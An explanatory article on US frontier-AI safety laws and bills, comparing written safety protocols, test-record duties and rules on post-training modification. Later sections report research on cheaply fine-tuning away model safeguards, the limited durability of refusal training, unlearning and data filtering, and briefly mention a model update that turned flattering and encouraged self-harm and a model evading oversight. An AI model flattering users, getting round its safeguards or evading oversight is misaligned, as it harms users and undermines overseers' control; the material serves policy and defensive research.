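# Pre-release safety requirements for frontier AI: written safeguards, replicable tests and conflicting results

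## The laws and bills that ask for written safeguards and repeatable tests

Pre-release safety requirements for frontier AI are legal duties that a company must meet before it lets other people use its most powerful general-purpose AI models. Since 2024, American lawmakers have repeatedly proposed two of them. The first is to write down how the company will stop the model from contributing to mass harm, including after someone has altered it. The second is to record the company's safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill containing both duties. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, while New York's governor signed the other after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. Law in both states now includes the duty to write down safeguards, but not the duty to make tests repeatable.

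### How a developer trains, tests and releases a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer (the company that builds the model) trains it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Most of the laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, a one followed by 26 zeros. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, defines a computing cluster as one that can perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Training would take longer in practice because real clusters never run at full capacity.

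The developer then usually fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, for instance so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. After release, the model often stays on the company's own computers, and customers send it requests. Some companies instead release an open-weight model, which means they publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change it. In both cases, people keep changing the model after release by fine-tuning it, giving it tools and building it into other software.

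Laws and bills differ on what counts as release. Under SB 1047, the pre-release duties applied before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, and this included use inside the company. New York's 2025 text was similar. Current laws count only making the model available to a third party as release. They deal with internal use separately, through confidential summaries that large developers send to a state office.

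A safety test is roughly an exam. The tester picks tasks that stand in for a dangerous ability, has the model attempt them and scores the answers. In an invented example, biologists write 200 questions about why a laboratory procedure with a virus keeps failing. The model gets 116 right, or 58 percent, while practising virologists average 40 percent. If the developer's written threshold is "better than the average virologist", the model has crossed it, and the developer must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model. But the score depends on the test conditions as well as the model's weights. With one attempt per question and no search tool, the same model might score 35 percent, which is below the threshold. An outsider who wants to check that score needs to know both conditions.

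None of the laws sets such a threshold. Developers must state their own thresholds and say how they apply them. Lawmakers did fix the scale of harm that counts. California's SB 1047 set it at mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and for crimes by a loosely supervised model, at least $500 million of damage. New York's legislators first chose 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. The current laws in both states use more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

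### From California's veto to New York's amendment

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the most demanding of these laws and bills. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training started, the developer had to adopt a written safety protocol and protect the model against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe post-training modification. The bill counted any later change to what the model can do as a post-training modification, such as fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software.

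The bill would have required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or enable one of the listed harms. The developer would also have had to keep information on the tests and their results with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", for as long as the model stayed available plus five years. The bill would have banned release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate the next day, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

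New York legislators reused much of SB 1047's wording in Assemblymember Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which passed in June 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives the full text. Its test-record clause matches California's almost word for word, including the five-year period, but is slightly broader. SB 1047 covered the tests in the developer's pre-release assessment, while the New York clause covered any assessment that the law or the developer's own protocol required. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether someone could modify the model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in a way that raised the risk. The New York act also banned unsafe releases, but it didn't require annual audits, and its duties began before release instead of before training.

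In California, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models after the veto. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. A staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is the safety protocol under a new name. They must also publish a report on each frontier model they release, with summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

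The analysis also lists provisions that legislators dropped to address opponents' concerns, including independent audits that would have started in 2030. The bill does not require developers to keep a record of replicable tests, and it does not ban unsafe releases. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The AI company Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

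Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. She and legislative leaders had agreed that the legislature would amend it in the new year and that the amended version would govern (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Andrews, reporting for the privacy association IAPP, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the amending bill on 8 January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

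The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the earlier RAISE Act article. The new article has no clause about recording tests so that third parties can replicate them, and it does not forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Morrison Foerster's client alert, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, lists three changes: who counts as a large developer, how high the fines go and when enforcement starts. It describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That is fair for the publishing duties, but readers could easily conclude that the duty to record tests also survived.

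New York's RAISE Act instead requires roughly what California's SB 53 does. A large developer must publish a framework and, with each new or substantially modified model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The developer can state in a summary that a model stayed under the threshold without giving the questions, the tools or the number of attempts. It may also have little testing to summarise. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing is enough.

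The replicable-test duty could conceivably come back. The amended law creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law, but Hochul didn't sign the postponement to 1 January 2027 until 27 March. On a literal reading, New York may have had the duty for about a week.

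The federal bill came last. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the same kind of published framework and add checks by private evaluators that the government licenses. Illinois legislators had already included outside audits in their own bill, SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to keep a replicable test record. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but it contains no standing ban on unsafe release. It would also bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. That would put much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act in doubt, although lawyers could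 dispute what "new" covers.

| Text | Written protocol | Duty on post-training modification | Replicable-test record | Ban on unsafe release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Yes, before training | Prevent unsafe changes and test for the risk | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | Yes, before release | Test for the risk | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yes | Report on substantially modified models; secure unreleased weights | No | No |
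| RAISE Act as amended (2026) | Yes | Same as SB 53 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Yes | Report on substantially modified models; secure nonpublic weights | No | No, but emergency orders |

A written protocol is the only requirement that all five texts share. The later texts' rules on modification differ from those in SB 1047, Wiener's first bill, in kind as well as in strength. SB 1047 would have required the developer to guard against dangerous changes to its model, including changes that outsiders might make. The later texts mainly require the developer to publish a new report when it releases a substantially changed version, and to prevent others from obtaining its unreleased weights.

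### The position in December 2026

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the only one of the five in force. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must therefore write and follow a protocol in California now, and in New York within weeks. Neither state requires them to keep test records that an outsider could use to repeat the tests.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. President Trump did sign an executive order shortly before 4 June 2026 to set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but Mollenkamp, in a CQ Roll Call report, describes those reviews as voluntary. Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The live proposals are these:

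- The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, the last action that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists, and in late August Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one co-sponsor was pressing for a committee vote in September.
- The Great American AI Act, the 269-page discussion draft from which Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
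- Obernolte's separate bill to put the federal AI standards office into law cleared the House Science Committee on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, but in mid-September Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor.
- In the Senate, Todd Young's S. 3952 would write the same office into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.
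- Senate Majority Leader John Thune has said he is working on an AI bill of his own, for which he had published no text by early October.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, a co-sponsor of Young's bill, has since gone further with a six-point framework, not yet a bill, under which the government and outside groups would test frontier models continuously against federal standards, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported in October.

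## What a written safety protocol must contain

Of the five texts, California's vetoed SB 1047 has the fullest list of what a developer must put in its safety protocol (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024, section 22603). The bill would have required a developer to put the protocol into effect before training began and to set it out in a "written and separate" document, so the developer could not assemble one later from blog posts and release notes. The protocol would also have had to make compliance a condition of training the model, running it or giving outsiders access to it.

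### The list in SB 1047

The first item on the list is the set of protections and procedures that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care if they all worked. Reasonable care is a legal standard that means acting as a careful developer would, whether or not things turn out well. A developer would state who may copy the weights, which requests the model refuses, what software screens its answers, and how staff cut off a customer who misuses it. A court or auditor would then ask whether those measures would be enough if they worked as planned, so minimal measures for a very dangerous model would fail even if the company carried them out faithfully.

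The next item required the developer to state its compliance requirements objectively, and in enough detail for itself or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had met them. "We test thoroughly for biological risk" would be too vague. "The biosecurity team runs the 200-question virology test on the final weights in the 30 days before release, and files the scores" would probably be specific enough, because an outsider could check it with only the filed scores and the dates of the test and the release. This item covers only whether compliance can be checked, so a developer could satisfy it with an easily checked promise to do very little. That promise would instead fall short on the item about protections.

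The protocol also had to identify a testing procedure, designed with reasonable care, to find out whether the model or a derivative of it poses an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms. In practice, the developer would write down the dangerous abilities it looks for, the tests, the conditions of each test, the threshold and the person who decides. The bill let developers take safeguards into account "as appropriate", so they could presumably test a model with its refusals and filters switched on. The protocol also had to explain how the tests account for post-training modification, and for the possibility that someone could use the model to modify models or build a new one in a dangerous way. For example, a developer might write that it gives the model a copy of its own weights and $10,000 of computing, then checks whether the model can remove the refusals from that copy.

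Two broader items required the developer to explain in detail how it would meet its obligations and put its safeguards into practice. This managerial part covers which team does what, by when and with what resources.

The protocol must also state the conditions for a full shutdown. The bill defined this as stopping training, the model itself and every derivative the developer controls, which leaves out copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves. A developer would list its triggers, such as a deployed model that keeps acting against instructions, or evidence that someone has stolen the weights. It would also want to name the person who can order a shutdown outside working hours. A separate clause required the developer to be able to shut down promptly and, when doing so, to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

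Finally, the protocol had to describe how the developer may change it. If a model scored 58 percent on a test with a threshold of 40, the bill did not directly forbid the developer from raising the threshold to 60 and releasing the model the next day. The developer did have to keep dated records of every revision and publish a materially changed protocol within 30 days, so outsiders would learn of the change, though possibly a month after the release.

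The clause also required the developer to implement the protocol "as written" and make named senior staff responsible for that. The developer had to review the protocol every year against the model's abilities and industry best practice, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as it kept its test records. It had to publish the protocol too, and could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. A company could probably hide the virology questions on those grounds, but it would struggle to justify hiding the pass mark. The state's Attorney General could ask for the full text.

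### From checkable requirements to an "approach"

New York's legislators at first copied the demand for checkable requirements, using nearly the same "readily ascertain" wording in an early State Senate print of the RAISE Act (S. 6953-A). By the time the bill passed, the protocol only had to enable the developer or a third party to comply with the act, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. This requirement is a good deal weaker, because instructions can help an employee comply without helping an outsider find out whether the employee did.

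SB 53 dropped the idea altogether. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, and assessing models against them
- applying safeguards according to the results
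- reviewing the results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing all this internally
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model getting round oversight

SB 53's list is broader in places than SB 1047's, which had no separate item on internal use or outside testers. But SB 1047 would have required protections good enough to meet a legal standard, while SB 53 requires a description. Under its wording, a developer that says of outside testers "we use them when we think it would help" has described its approach. SB 53 also has no item on shutdown conditions.

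The amended RAISE Act covers the same ten matters, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). Gluck suspects the change of verb makes no legal difference, though "handles" might reflect a greater interest in what the company actually does. Gluck's comparison leaves out the words "in detail", which probably matter more. A regulator could reasonably argue that one sentence on outside testers is not detailed. The state's new AI office could also set by rule how much detail is enough.

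The two current laws are slightly stricter than SB 1047 about revisions but looser about secrecy. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers may also redact text to protect their own cybersecurity or national security. They must say what type of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but neither section entitles officials to see it on request.

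### Writing a protocol, following it and being safe

These laws and bills impose up to three duties: to write a protocol with certain contents, to follow it, and to reach a safe outcome whatever the protocol contains. SB 1047 had all three. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have the first two, and also ban materially false or misleading statements about compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

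The third duty, a "safe outcome", concerns how dangerous the model was when the company released it and what the company did about that danger. Even SB 1047 did not make a developer liable simply because its model contributed to a disaster. It banned release when there was an *unreasonable* risk of one, and it required reasonable care in choosing safeguards. This duty is still quite different from a duty to follow the company's own document.

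A vague protocol might read: "We assess our models for serious biological risks as appropriate. Where we find elevated risk, we may add further safeguards before release." A precise one might read: "Before release, the biosecurity team gives the final model the 200-question virology test, with web search and ten attempts per question. If the model scores above 40 percent, we do not release it until an outside team has spent 300 hours trying to get past its safeguards and has succeeded in under 1 percent of attempts."

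| What the developer does | Has it broken the vague protocol? | Has it broken the precise protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Allows one attempt per question, gets 35 percent, releases | No | Yes, it promised ten attempts |
| Gets 58 percent, releases without calling in an outside team | No, it only said it "may" add safeguards | Yes |
| Runs no biology test at all | Arguable, since it can claim that a test was not "appropriate" | Yes |
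| Does everything in the protocol, and the model later helps someone kill thousands | No | No |

In the first three rows the two companies behave identically, but the one that wrote the better document is in more legal trouble. The model in the first row may even be harmless. It might have scored 37 percent with ten attempts, and the company would still have broken its protocol. In the last row neither company has broken its protocol, so only a duty about outcomes would apply to them. Under SB 1047 the state would then have had to show that the risk was already unreasonable at release, which a terrible result doesn't prove by itself.

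The duty to write a protocol, by contrast, exposes the company with the vague text to more legal risk than the other company. That text would almost certainly have failed SB 1047, because nobody could readily ascertain whether the company had followed it. It is much harder to say what is wrong with the text under SB 53. In New York, a lawyer could attack it for lack of detail, and the amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) lets the attorney general sue over failure to publish a "compliant document" as well as over failure to follow one. The company would also risk breaking the rule on misleading statements in either state if it publicly claimed to have tested rigorously for biological risk when it had run no test.

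### What companies have actually published

Real protocols are mostly closer to the vague example. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company got between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, with firm commitments scoring higher than discretionary ones. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others reviewed all 780.

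Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind got 20 percent, xAI 16 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could score 54 percent by copying the best existing text on every criterion.

The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so 34 percent is not a failing score. The scores cover what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. Companies also earn points for having a commitment, whatever its quality, so one could score well with a threshold that is far too high. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The ranking also depends on what the scorer counts. Meta scored 21 percent here and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers areas such as safety research, gave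 Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

The individual criteria are more useful than the totals, because several correspond roughly to items in SB 1047:

- **Protections.** Amazon got 74 percent for its measures against theft of the weights, with nearly three pages of detail that go down to the encryption standard. xAI and Naver got zero. For safeguards against misuse by customers the best score was only 40 percent, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared.
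- **Checkable requirements.** Eight of the twelve got 10 percent or less for numerical thresholds on dangerous abilities, and typically wrote of "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them.
- **Testing.** Anthropic did best on monitoring dangerous abilities, with 64 percent. It was the only company to say how often it would test both by the calendar and by growth in computing power. Seven companies barely addressed how often they would test.
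- **Stopping.** Four companies got 50 percent for their commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short, and the rest got 25 or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".
- **Who decides.** This was a relative strength. Ten companies got at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.

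Some parts of a protocol can be precise. OpenAI defined one threshold for AI self-improvement as achieving a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. People could argue over what counts as a generation, but that is something they can measure.

Some companies have instead made their protocols less specific or weakened their commitments. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of acceleration that would trigger one of its thresholds, but the next version mentions only "historical rates". xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, and by August this had become "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, which SB 53 now requires companies to provide. In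 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had scored and dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do, explaining its reasons at length.

### Does binding a developer to its own words reward vagueness?

The table of invented protocols suggests an awkward argument against laws like SB 53. Premise by premise, it goes like this:

1. The state can fine a large developer for not complying with its own framework.
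2. The developer writes the framework.
3. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and the breach is easier to prove.
4. The state cannot take a developer to court for being vague.
5. Fines matter enough to affect how developers write.
6. So developers will write vaguely.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. Whether the fourth is true depends on which law applies. It is roughly true of SB 53, doubtful under New York's law because of the words "in detail", and false of SB 1047, under which a vague protocol would have been a violation. California's Attorney General could have asked a court to order a clearer protocol, but a fine would have been possible only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The protocol's quality would also have been relevant when a court judged whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 1047's ban on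 unsafe release did not depend on the protocol, so a developer could not have escaped it by promising nothing.

The fifth premise is weaker than it looks. According to Gluck, California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers. Companies also write these documents for customers, governments and potential employees, some of whom like detail. But a company's lawyers may fear a public finding of breach more than the fine.

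The evidence is suggestive at best. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month later, left the thresholds out. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, but the scorers assessed its older voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Both cases fit the argument, but neither shows why the company acted as it did. Most of the vague language in the study dates from before any American state could fine companies for breaking their commitments, so SB 53 didn't create the vagueness, though it may give companies a reason to keep it.

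Some vagueness can also be justified, because tests go out of date quickly. A developer that commits in January to a particular virology test may find by June that every model passes it, and would then have to keep running a useless test or publicly rewrite its framework. Rewriting the framework seems tolerable, since the law already provides for it, but it makes a company look as if it is changing its standards to suit itself.

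Lawmakers have three main ways to respond. The most direct is to set minimum contents. SB 1047 did this by requiring a protocol to contain checkable requirements, a testing procedure and shutdown conditions, and by making it a violation to leave them out. This addresses the fourth premise, but it works less well against a company whose precise commitments are trivial or minimal, so someone still has to judge whether they are good enough.

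One way to make that judgement is to compare the protocol with those of other developers. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with similarly powerful models. Being vaguer than its rivals could therefore count against a company. But if all the protocols are vague, "comparable" is a low standard, and the median is only 18 percent. Some frameworks already make safeguards depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's 2025 version, for example, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same abilities without equivalent ones. Comparing protocols item by item would be more demanding than comparing them as a whole, because on most items at least one company has written something much better than the median.

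How much an outside audit helps against vagueness depends on what the auditor may examine. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised roughly annual outside reviews, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer working within that limit could not find a company in violation of "we may add further safeguards", because the company complies whether or not it adds any. The annual audits in SB 1047 would have given auditors the unredacted material and covered compliance with the whole section, including the clause on objective requirements. An auditor could therefore have reported the vague wording as a violation.

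## Unsafe modification after training

Changing a model after a safety test can make the result out of date, so SB 1047 had separate rules for changed models. New York's 2025 act kept only the ones about testing, and the federal bill takes quite a different approach.

### What counts as a modification or a derivative

The California Legislature defined post-training modification to cover changes to a model's capabilities "by any means", so even connecting an otherwise unchanged model to a web browser counts.

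The bill's list of "covered model derivatives" includes exact copies of a covered model, copies modified without fine-tuning, certain fine-tuned copies, and copies combined with other software. A downloaded copy is therefore a derivative even if no one has modified it.

The bill attached three main duties to these terms:

- **Protect.** Before training, the developer had to set up reasonable cybersecurity protections against unsafe modification, including administrative and physical ones. This covered only the model itself and derivatives "controlled by the developer".
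- **Test.** The developer's testing procedure had to assess whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, whoever controlled them.
- **Take care.** Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling one of the listed harms. This duty, like the ban on unsafe release, did not stop at copies under the developer's control.

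The difference matters a lot to a company that publishes its weights. The company would have had no duty to stop strangers from tampering with copies on their own computers, which it couldn't do anyway. But before publishing, it would have had to consider what strangers could turn those copies into, and withhold the weights if the risk was unreasonable.

### When the modifier becomes responsible

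Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a frontier model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill's main definition paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, which implies a price of $1 million per 10^24 operations. At that price, 3×10^25 operations would cost $30 million.

Suppose a medical-software firm downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it with 5×10^24 operations, at a cost of $5 million. The firm is below both limits, so it is not a developer and has no duties under the bill. The company that trained the original model should have considered this kind of change in its tests and safeguards.

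Now suppose the firm uses 4×10^25 operations and pays $40 million. The law treats the result as a new frontier model. The firm needs its own safety protocol before fine-tuning starts, must test the model before release, and must take reasonable care over whatever others make from it. But if computing became five times cheaper, the same job would cost $8 million and the firm would again have no duties. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold would have moved only with inflation, so cheaper computing would gradually have shifted responsibility back to the original developer.

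The text also has a gap. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million and stayed within 3×10^25 operations. Read literally, the firm's $5 million version is neither a new frontier model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This looks like a drafting slip. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a walkthrough from the bill's supporters, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version. A court could also have reasoned that the original model had "materially enabled" a harm even though someone modified it first, but a defendant's lawyers would surely have raised the gap.

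Almost any realistic attacker would stay below the threshold. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a determined, expert adversary with a seven-figure computing budget, which is less than $10 million. The threshold therefore shifts responsibility only to companies that come close to rebuilding a model, and leaves the original developer to deal with modifications by everyone else.

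European rules use a different test, described in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026): a modifier takes on a provider's duties once its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This test can cover a cheap but dangerous change, but a small firm may find it harder to tell whether it has significantly altered a risk than to add up its computing bill.

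The FRONTIER Act mostly concerns an earlier event, when the developer gives others a new way to use or change its model. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as opening a new fine-tuning service, releasing weights or adding a feature. A developer that sells access to a model and later posts its unchanged weights online has therefore made a substantial modification, and must publish a new report on the model by the time it releases the weights.

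The definition is somewhat circular, since a change counts only if it calls for an assessment. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write clearer criteria. The bill has no equivalent of the $10 million threshold. It also counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together towards 10^26 operations, so a small firm that cheaply fine-tunes a huge open-weight model could arguably become a frontier developer and have to publish its own reports.

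### Which safeguards work against whom

The developer's options depend mainly on whether the weights are still on its own computers. The table lists four people who might modify a model.

| Safeguard | Employee | Thief | Fine-tuning customer | Downloader of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to the weights | Yes | Only before the theft | Yes, the customer never receives them | No |
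| Screening the examples used for fine-tuning | Only inside company systems | No | Partly | No |
| Filters on requests and answers | Yes, if the employee cannot switch them off | No | Yes | No |
| Cutting off access or shutting down | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Safeguards built into the weights | For a while | For a while | For a while | For a while |

An employee could make a copy of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, or put a version into service without its filters. To prevent this, a developer might limit who can copy the weights, require two people to approve changes and log every access. SB 1047 left the choice of measures to the company. If a critical failure of these controls demonstrably increased the risk of a listed harm, the bill gave the company 72 hours to report it to the Attorney General.

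Nearly all the measures that help against theft have to be taken before the weights are stolen. Afterward, the thief can run the model without filters, and the developer's shutdown switch doesn't work on the stolen copy. The bill required developers to plan for "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who try many routes in, such as a foreign intelligence service.

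A fine-tuning service is safer for the developer because the customer uploads examples and the developer does the training. The developer can check who the customer is, screen the examples, test the changed model and close the account. But screening isn't reliable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning removed safeguards both from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through the company's service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes detecting training examples that a customer has disguised as still an open problem. If screening fails, the developer can still filter what the changed model produces.

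None of this works against someone who downloads open weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

Most people who download a model lack the skill or motive to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues sort potential modifiers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and stress that these groups interact. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users, who then don't need the skill to do it themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically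 to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so the medical-software firm might do this by accident without noticing.

### How long built-in safeguards last

Once someone has stolen or downloaded a model's weights, the only technical safeguards left are those built into the weights. Developers can put them there in three main ways. They can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, use "unlearning" (further training meant to suppress particular knowledge), or filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

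Further training can undo refusal training and unlearning, usually within dozens of steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights. Developers of new defences often report that their defences withstand training on thousands of examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, the best have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

Filtering the training data looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and in one version a small AI classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents.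 Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training and didn't noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology. They first had to clean up the test, because always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 percent. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text also failed to restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards.

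Filtering does not stop a model from using harmful information supplied to it later, which matters because the legal definition includes giving a model tools or data. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it could answer questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, helped. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

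The attack was also cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. By the usual rule of thumb, it used roughly 10^19 operations, less than one two-millionth of SB 1047's threshold for modifiers. An attacker who fails after 10,000 steps can continue training. Casper and colleagues doubt whether even thousands of steps are a meaningful barrier, though finding suitable training text may be harder than paying for the chips.

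Two studies from 2026 tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In their largest models (1.8 billion weights), an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore medical knowledge as after a common unlearning method. With whole-document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much.

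Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then counted how much medical text it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one:

| Method, at about 1 billion weights | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
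|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 |

The twentyfold gain over filtering alone is impressive, although it was only threefold in the smallest model. Still, two million tokens is perhaps fifteen books' worth of text, or about 0.01 percent of the model's training data. The model also lost some knowledge of biology. The two million tokens aren't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured its answers to exam questions. Such differences in measurement are common. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field.

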